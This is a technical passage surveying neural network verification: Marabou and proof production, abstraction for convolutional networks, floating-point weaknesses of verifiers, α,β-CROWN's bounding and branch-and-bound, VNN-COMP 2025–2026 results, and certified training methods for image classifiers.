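The same method can test a defence. In the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because no attack can find an adversarial example closer than the minimum, the average gain on these images holds against future attacks as well as those known at the time. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, training moved the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

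The adversarially trained network was also easier to verify, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. They counted the ReLUs that changed state between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But that count compares only two points, whereas the difficulty of a proof depends on how many ReLUs are unstable anywhere in the ball.

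### From Reluplex to Marabou

Katz, Barrett and colleagues released Marabou in 2019 as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. It accepts convolutional networks and any piecewise-linear activation function, including the maximum of several values. Reluplex tightened bounds using one constraint at a time, while Marabou also uses the structure of the whole network. It can bound an inner unit by a weighted sum of the inputs, which preserves the information that two units depend on the same pixel. If a query exceeds a short time limit, Marabou can divide the input region into smaller ones and give each a longer limit. More ReLUs are stable in a smaller region, and several processors can work on the regions at once.

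According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the current version of Marabou no longer runs Reluplex by default. The new procedure, DeepSoI, adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, whereas Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time. For a ReLU with input b and output f, where the linear constraints already ensure f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, the violation can be measured as the smaller of f and f − b. If the total stays above zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that affects it most.

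Splits also take less computation in Marabou 2.0. It gives each ReLU an extra variable, a = f − b, where b is the ReLU's input and f is its output. Setting the upper bound of a to 0 makes the ReLU active, and setting the upper bound of f to 0 makes it inactive, so a split changes a few bounds and adds no equations. This more than halved the running time of the simplex engine. Marabou 2.0 was compared with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, with one processor core and an hour for each query. It was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

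Marabou can also check robustness to some image changes that fall outside a small perturbation ball. Users can write uniform haze or a change of brightness as linear constraints on the pixels. For a change of weather, Wu and colleagues describe connecting the classifier to a second network that generates altered images and verifying the two together. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so its value depends on how realistic those images are.

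### Smaller stand-ins for convolutional networks

Most image classifiers are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, and all the units share one set of weights. Max-pooling layers then keep the largest value in each small group. Verifiers usually expand such a network into an ordinary one, which is less compact and has thousands of units to analyse.

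Abstraction replaces the network with a smaller one that can produce every output of the original and possibly others. If a property holds for the smaller network, it also holds for the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, 2019) uses this principle. Earlier abstraction methods merged units, but *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) instead cuts the connections into a late layer and treats that layer's units as free inputs, limited only by bounds computed beforehand. It can then remove every earlier unit that no longer influences the output.

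For example, let two units h₁ and h₂ both copy an input x between −1 and 1, and let the output be y = h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. Cutting the connection into h₂ lets h₂ take any value between −1 and 1, so y can range from −2 to 2. If the query is whether y can reach 5, the answer is no for the smaller network and therefore for the original. If the query is whether y can reach 1, the smaller network has the counterexample x = 1, h₂ = −1, which is spurious because the original network outputs 0 at x = 1. The method then restores some connections and repeats the query. In the worst case it restores the whole original network, so the method remains complete.

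Ostrovsky and colleagues tested this on three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 units, using 100 queries per network at each of three radii (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03). Marabou with abstraction solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone, and took 15.7% less time on average on the queries that both solved. Nearly all the benefit came from proofs. Abstraction proved robustness for 61 queries on which Marabou alone ran out of time, but when a query had a real counterexample, the method often had to return to the full network.

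At least one of the two verifiers solved 575 of the 900 queries. A proof in this experiment is not a full certificate, because each query covered only the runner-up label and not the other eight.

Another abstraction method, *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), cut Marabou's verification time by up to 86.3% on tests that included MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* had already reported results for much larger image networks, with over 100,000 ReLUs. It uses a different exact method, which represents the state of each undecided ReLU by a yes-or-no variable. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. An exact search on a network with over 100,000 ReLUs is realistic only if bounds fix the state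 of nearly all of them in advance, so the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) run an image through the convolutional and pooling layers, then use Reluplex to check only the remaining layers, over a ball around the resulting features. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, they work backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers to construct an image. Ostrovsky and colleagues had already discussed this design in 2022.

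Their MNIST network has just over 4,000 ReLUs and 94.98% accuracy. For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved that the label stays the same when each feature changes by at most 0.2. At 0.3 the label could become 5, and at 0.5 it could also become 8. These radii measure changes to features, not pixels. A tiny change to the image might move a feature by more than 0.2, so the proof does not certify any ball of images unless there is also a bound on how much the convolutional layers can magnify a change.

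The step back to an image is also unreliable. To undo max-pooling, Xu and colleagues lower any value that exceeds the target but never raise one. If a group contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the counterexample needs a maximum of 7, the group stays as it is and its maximum is still 6. The constructed image therefore needs to be tested separately on the network. The original network mislabelled all the constructed images in the test set. After retraining on similar images, it labelled 99.65% of those test images correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 0.09 percentage points. The framework is therefore useful for generating training images, but it does not extend Reluplex's guarantees from features to pixels.

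### When a verifier is wrong

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. A single wrong "unsatisfiable" answer could also cause a set of sufficient pixels to omit one that affects the label. Verifiers are complicated and can contain bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits.

A network computes sums of thousands of terms, and in the common 32-bit floating-point format the order of the additions can change the answer. The format keeps about seven decimal digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. As a result, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

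Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to attack verified networks. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched for pairs of images in which a complete verifier certifies the first, but the second lies inside the certified ball and gets a different label when the network runs. They did not tamper with these networks, but they also built others that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results, which matters if a company accepts an outside supplier's network because a verifier has approved it. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* also exploits rounding, this time in a complete verifier's solver, to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

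Even a verifier with no rounding errors could be wrong about the network that users run, because that network also rounds. An attacker can include a unit that computes a sum like the one above, whose value depends on the order of the additions, and use it to swap two classes only on certain software or hardware. By 2025, researchers had built such networks and proved that they misled every sound verifier the researchers knew of.

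All these failures come from deliberate searches or constructions, so they don't show how often ordinary certificates are wrong. They do show that soundness in exact arithmetic is not enough against an adversary. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to model the rounding in both programs, either exactly or conservatively. A conservative verifier can widen its bounds by the largest possible rounding error, but it will then leave more borderline images undecided.

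### Proofs that another program can check

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou so that when it returns "unsatisfiable", it also records a proof that a much simpler program can check.

Their toy network has two ReLUs in a row: f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y = max(0, −2f₁). The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The proof splits on the states of the ReLUs. The first ReLU cannot be inactive, because its input is at least 2 − 1 = 1. If the second is inactive, the output is 0, which is too low. If both are active, the second ReLU's input b₂ must be at least 0, and two equations hold:

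f₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

b₂ + 2f₁ = 0

For this last case, the proof consists of two numbers, −2 and 1, known as Farkas coefficients. The checker multiplies the first equation by −2 and the second by 1, then adds them. The f₁ terms cancel:

b₂ + 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 0

Given the bounds, the left side is at least 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, so it cannot equal 0. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such coefficients exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

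A full proof is a tree with a branch for each state of every ReLU that Marabou split on and a contradiction at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits cover both states and that the coefficients produce the contradictions, without repeating the search. Some steps also need a lemma, which records a new bound and the rule that justifies it. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, but this doesn't follow from any combination of linear equations.

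On ACAS Xu, recording proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than answering the original query. Wu and colleagues report proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the over 1.46 million branch ends in these proofs, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through, and in 2024 a formally verified checker with exact arithmetic was under development. Such a checker would remove the need to trust Marabou's search, but its guarantee would still apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the rounded version that the user runs.

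Proofs can also become extremely large, because Marabou stores every lemma it derives, whether or not the proof needs it. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each contradiction to find the lemmas it uses. The contradiction above uses the lower bounds of b₂ and x₁ and the upper bound of x₂, so a lemma that tightened the upper bound of x₁ would be unnecessary there. They then look for further lemmas that each step can do without, and delete any lemma that no branch needs. On several benchmarks, the best version of their method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to verification time.

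## Bounding the outputs and splitting the hard cases with α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that computes a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the perturbation ball. If the bound is positive, the label cannot change. If it is zero or negative, the bound may simply be too loose, so α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic very quickly, which lets the method handle much larger image networks than Reluplex could. Huan Zhang and eight colleagues won the award for the highest score with it at VNN-COMP (2021), the second edition of the field's annual contest, and it has won every edition since.

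A network with two inputs is enough to show each step. Let the original picture have x₁ = x₂ = 0 and let ε = 1, so both inputs range over [−1, 1]. There is one rival class, and the margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The margin is 2.5 at the original picture, and its true minimum in the ball is 0.5, reached when x₁ = 1. The label is therefore robust, and the verifier has to prove it.

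### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to prove that it stays positive.

The bound is loose because it allows both ReLUs to output 2 at once. That would require x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, so x₁ = 2, which is outside the ball. Interval bounds ignore the fact that two units depend on the same input. In a deep network, the resulting looseness grows from layer to layer unless training has kept the intervals narrow.

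### Linear bounds, from the margin back to the pixels

Linear bounds keep track of shared inputs by expressing each limit as a weighted sum of the inputs. A stable ReLU causes no difficulty, because it equals either 0 or z throughout the ball. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier uses the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

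With l = −2 and u = 2, this line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The smallest value of 0.5 − x₁ in the ball is −0.5, so the bound has improved by 1 but still fails. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, each ReLU outputs 1 while the line gives 1.5.

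In a network with many layers, the verifier works backwards from the margin, which it first writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. A ReLU with a negative weight lowers the margin most when its output is large, so the verifier replaces it with the upper line. For a ReLU with a positive weight, it uses a line below the ReLU. It then writes each ReLU's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats these steps until only pixels remain in the sum.

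The result is a linear function w·x + b that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball has a simple formula:

w·x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

For an ℓ2 ball, the length of w, √(w₁² + w₂² + …), replaces the sum in brackets. Linear bounds can therefore handle ℓ2 balls, which Reluplex cannot encode.

The verifier needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw these lines. To get them, it works forward one layer at a time, treating each unit in turn as if it were the output and running the same backward calculation from there (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FOCUSBRANCH*). Tight bounds in an early layer therefore give closer lines both in that layer and in all the later ones.

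The three methods certify different radii on the example. If both inputs range over [−ε, ε], the bounds are as follows.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves the label for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4ε | ε < 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | 2.5 − 3ε | ε < 0.833 |
| Exact minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | ε < 1.25 |

### Tunable slopes: α

For a ReLU with a positive weight, the verifier can choose among many lower lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The example has no such choice, because both of its ReLUs have negative weights. Suppose, then, that there is a third class, against which the margin is

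m′ = 0.5 − x₁ + ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

If both slopes are 0, the bound is 0.5 − x₁, and if both are 1, it is 0.5 + x₁. Each has a minimum of −0.5. One slope of 0 and one of 1 give 0.5 + x₂ or 0.5 − x₂, which is no better. But if both slopes are ½, the lower lines add up to (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁, which cancels the −x₁ term. The bound is then 0.5 everywhere, so the verifier rules out the third class without any splitting.

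α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that raise the bound. As Ladner and colleagues report, it tunes the slopes for the hidden units' bounds and the final bound together. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making a proof unsound.

### Branch and bound

Tuning cannot improve the bound of −0.5 on the original margin m, because that bound comes entirely from the upper lines. The verifier therefore splits on an unstable ReLU, as Reluplex does. In each of the two resulting cases, that ReLU is linear and needs no upper line.

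| Case | Linear lower bound on m | Minimum in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The case z₁ ≤ 0 needs no further splitting. The case z₁ ≥ 0 still has a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, so the verifier splits it again on z₂, and both halves give a lower bound of 0.5. The three resulting cases cover the whole ball, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere, which certifies that the label cannot change. The scores can still change substantially inside the certified ball, since the margin can fall from 2.5 to 0.5.

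Interval bounds would not have completed this proof even with the same splits. In the last case, they cannot cancel x₂, so they would again allow both ReLUs to output 2 and give a bound of −1.5.

This procedure, called branch and bound, keeps a list of unsettled cases, bounds each one, drops those with a positive bound and splits the others. The cases form a tree, which in the example has five nodes. Several contest tools also run an attack first, since a counterexample makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

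Since verification is NP-complete, the tree can grow exponentially in the worst case. α,β-CROWN keeps it smaller by using a rule of thumb to choose which ReLU to split and by adding cutting planes. These are extra linear constraints that every actual input satisfies but that rule out some combinations of ReLU outputs the lines allow. In the example, adding the constraint ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2 would prove the label without any splits. Such constraints are hard to find in a network with thousands of ReLUs.

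### Multipliers for the split constraints: β

A split fixes the ReLU's state and also adds a constraint, such as z₁ ≤ 0, that excludes part of the ball from the case. But the formula for the minimum still covers the whole ball. This didn't affect the minimums in the cases above, because every linear function in the table has a lowest point that satisfies its own split constraints.

For the third class, a verifier can run out of ReLUs to split and still have a negative bound. Suppose it splits both ReLUs for m′ and considers the case where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Both ReLUs output 0, so m′ = 0.5 − x₁, and its minimum over the ball is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. No point with x₁ = 1 belongs to this case, though, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and so x₁ cannot be positive. The verifier cannot split the case further to correct the bound, because both ReLUs are already fixed.

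The remedy is a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split constraint. If z₁ ≤ 0, then adding βz₁ can only lower the function within the case, so a lower bound on the sum is still a lower bound on the margin. (For a constraint z₁ ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz₁.) With β = ½ for both constraints,

m′ ≥ 0.5 − x₁ + ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = 0.5

The bound is now positive over the entire ball, so this case is verified. α,β-CROWN tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent, so it doesn't have to call a general-purpose linear solver for each case. The multipliers play much the same role as the Farkas coefficients in Marabou's proofs. Once all the ReLUs have fixed states, the best multipliers give the exact minimum, so in exact arithmetic the method is complete.

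### The 2025 contest

Seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A benchmark is a set of related tasks, and it belongs to the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum score in the regular track was 1,600. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 tasks, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample, and gave no wrong answers.

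The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer matters for tools such as SobolBox, which estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox gave 55 wrong answers and came last.

The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, depended on how the organisers checked counterexamples. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 tasks and initially scored highest. But some of the counterexamples that would have refuted its proofs had failed by tiny amounts when the organisers ran them on their own hardware. When the organisers allowed an error of 10⁻⁶, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and it fell to last place on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN then had the top score on all 16 benchmarks.

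The table shows its 2025 results on image classifiers.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 and 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
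| Fully connected networks, three datasets | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and small changes leave most ReLUs stable. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller and have a radius of only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their tasks undecided after 100 seconds each. Transformers contain operations other than ReLUs, including products of two varying quantities, which are harder to enclose between straight lines. For the traffic signs, where the radius ranged from 1 to 15 brightness steps, the verifier proved none of the tasks. It either found a counterexample, even for some of the smallest changes, or left the task undecided.

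These shares measure how a verifier does on the cases left after the easy ones were removed, so they are not certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks, and removed images that simple linear bounds could certify. For the transformers, it also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded.

### The state in July 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 contest, whose organisers presented the results on July 24. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, well ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Ladner and colleagues report that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines methods that earlier tools introduced, including tunable slopes, with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. In the regular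 track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and Vibecheck gave none.

On the same two CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 tasks, up from 129 the year before, and Vibecheck solved 158. Both tools had 100 seconds per task.

Another entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It runs an attack, then tries linear bounds with and without tuned slopes, and stops if they fail. Across the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. On CIFAR-100 it proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 tasks. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap, and the CIFAR-100 tasks exclude the images that suit it best. Even so, attacks alone find most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs need more than one round of linear bounds.

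Konstantin Kaulen proposed a new benchmark that contains networks trained to be easy to certify. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
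| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) timed out. Even this few timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

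For the contest, Kaulen then selected 60 images of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. With an average of six minutes per task, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

The contest still doesn't require tools to supply proofs that another program can check, though Marabou can supply them. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. For now, an unsound "robust" answer is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers know the right answer in advance. One 2025 benchmark tested for such errors with 50 tasks that all had well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the benchmark, found every one. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the tasks as robust, and another tool, CORA, wrongly reported 18.

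### What limits the method

On hard images, α,β-CROWN spends most of its time computing bounds for one case after another. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded its search trees for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported sizes from 163 to 2,535 nodes. Many of those nodes are not needed in the final proof, because the bound usually rises with each split along a path until it becomes positive, and only the case where it becomes positive needs a proof.

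Ren and colleagues therefore fix several ReLUs at once and skip levels along the path. Suppose the bound first becomes positive after 12 splits. Checking every level would take 12 calculations, but checking levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then 12, 10 and 11, takes eight. A second version uses the rate at which the bound is rising to predict where it will cross zero. On 500 problems, the methods cut average verification time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at best.

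Such jumps rely on the bound rising steadily, but it can fall after a split because α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes again each time. On four of the networks, at least 97% of paths never had such a drop, compared with 72.3% on the deeper MNIST network, and most drops were brief. The savings amount to a useful but fairly constant factor, so a problem that needs ten more levels of splitting can still need about a thousand times as many cases.

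A different difficulty arises when an attacker may give any value to a limited number of pixels, so that ε is a count (an ℓ0 radius). Linear bounds can handle this in principle, because the minimum of a linear function is its value at the original image minus the ε largest drops that single pixels can cause. But the verifier repeats this calculation for every hidden unit, and each unit's bound assumes that the attacker changes the ε pixels that are worst for that unit. These pixels differ between units and the attacker can't change them all at once, so the combined bound is too loose. Checking each set of pixels separately isn't practical either, since even for ε = 5, a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets.

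Deng and colleagues keep the linear bounds, but their tool, FocusBranch, branches on which pixels the attacker may change instead of on the states of ReLUs. Each case specifies a set of pixels and limits how many changes may fall outside it. If the bound fails, the tool either adds a pixel to the set or breaks a large set into smaller, overlapping ones that together cover every possibility. For example, every pair from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 appears in at least one of the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, so three cases can replace six. When no further branching is possible, the tool uses an exact solver.

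When five pixels were changed, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier tool. The average times were 75 and 151 seconds. The result shows that the choice of what to split matters a great deal. However, the networks were small classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show that the approach scales to networks like VGG16.

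Verifiers also repeat a lot of work when they receive many similar queries about one image, such as when computing a set of sufficient pixels. Proof sharing is meant to avoid this for verifiers that only propagate bounds. After one successful proof, the verifier stores a template, which is a box of values at some hidden layer for which the remaining layers provably give the right label. If a later query's values at that layer fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

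In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain why this often fails. A template that covers a query must include every value the query allows, so any ReLU that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template. If different queries make different ReLUs unstable, all those ReLUs are unstable in a template that covers every query, and its bounds become too loose to prove the label. Narrower templates prove the label but cover few queries.

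Even a good template saves only part of the work. In a network with seven layers that each take the same time to analyze, a template after layer 2 that covers half the queries saves half of five sevenths of the time, or about 36%, not counting the time spent building and checking templates. Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that samples a few queries to decide where to put templates and whether to use any. On a large set of tasks with few-pixel changes, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of using templates.

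## Networks trained to be certified, by interval bounds or Lipschitz layers

Most image classifiers yield almost no certificates at the usual radii, even with the best verifiers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10. One network in each pair was trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The other had certified training, which also uses bounds like those a verifier computes. A branch-and-bound verifier with α,β-CROWN's bounds then spent up to ten minutes on each of the first 500 test images.

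| Radius | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained networks resist the attacks slightly better, but the verifier can prove almost none of that robustness. Certified training makes most of a network's robustness provable, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255.

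Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to bound. Suppose an input x is close to 1 and may vary by ±ε. One network passes x through a single ReLU. Another computes 10x and 9x in separate ReLUs and subtracts the second from the first. Both output x, so both outputs vary by ±ε. Interval bounds give ±ε for the first network but ±19ε for the second, because they allow 10x to be at its highest while 9x is at its lowest. Linear bounds are exact here, but they have the same kind of problem with unstable ReLUs. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training favours the first network, since the two have the same loss on every image.

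### Training on the bounds

Training usually reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

where each m is the correct class's score minus the score of one rival. The loss is close to zero when all these margins are large. A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the perturbation ball, but finding the highest loss in the ball is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked image instead, which may be too low. Certified training puts the interval lower bounds on the margins into the formula, and the result may be too high:

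loss at an attacked image ≤ highest loss in the ball ≤ loss on the interval bounds

In the two-input example used to explain α,β-CROWN, the lowest margin in the ball was 0.5 and the interval bound was −1.5. If an attack lowers the margin only to 1, the loss is 0.31 at the attack's margin, 0.47 at the lowest margin and 1.70 at the interval bound. Training on the loss at the interval bound raises that bound until it is positive, and a positive bound is itself a certificate.

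Training on interval bounds alone (IBP, for interval bound propagation) costs a lot of accuracy, because it penalises the network with weights 10 and 9 as if its output really could vary by 19ε. The network therefore avoids comparing units that depend on the same pixels, even where the comparison would be harmless and useful. Newer methods mix the two losses. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

loss = α · (loss on the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at an attacked image)

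With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 1.01. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives a margin of −0.25 and a loss of 0.83. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box inside the ball, around an attacked image. A low value of any of these mixed losses does not prove robustness, because it may be below the true worst-case loss. This does not affect the certificates, which come from a verifier that runs after training.

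The best weight depends on the radius. For CC-IBP, De Palma used α = 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can have a large effect because the interval bounds of a deep network can be extremely loose. If the bound on a margin is −1,000, it lowers the averaged margin by 10. To keep such values from disrupting early training, ε starts near zero and rises gradually, taking half of the 160 passes through the data at 2/255.

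### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that training methods based on bounds tighter than interval bounds, such as linear bounds, have consistently performed worse. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

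A jump can arise at a single ReLU. Suppose the verifier bounds the ReLU from below by the line z when most of its input range is positive, and by the line 0 when most of it is negative. If a tiny change in a weight moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lowest point of the line drops from 0 to −1. Gradient descent takes small steps and cannot account for such a jump in advance. Interval bounds, by contrast, move smoothly as the weights change.

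According to Melis and colleagues, Mao and colleagues showed that interval training makes interval bounds tighter for the resulting network, while other training methods do not. Interval bounds that are very loose on an ordinary network can therefore be quite accurate on a network trained with them.

Looser bounds are not always better, however. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retuned CROWN-IBP and interval-only training at 2/255. CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% accuracy and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for intervals alone. At 8/255, intervals alone gave higher certified accuracy. The best CROWN-IBP settings also relied on linear bounds to the end of training at 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255. Looser bounds seem to help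 most at large radii, where many more ReLUs are unstable.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Two recent methods train the new network to imitate a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that keeps the new network's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the interval part of the loss but replaces the attack part with a term that trains the new network to give an attacked image nearly the same class probabilities as the teacher gives the original image. In a matched comparison, imitating the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than imitating its hidden layer.

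The table lists accuracy and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. De Palma's own figures, for CC-IBP and CC-Dist, are averages over six training runs. For each method that Kaulen and colleagues retuned, the table shows results for the setting with the highest certified accuracy among those they list.

| Method | Results from | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
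| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
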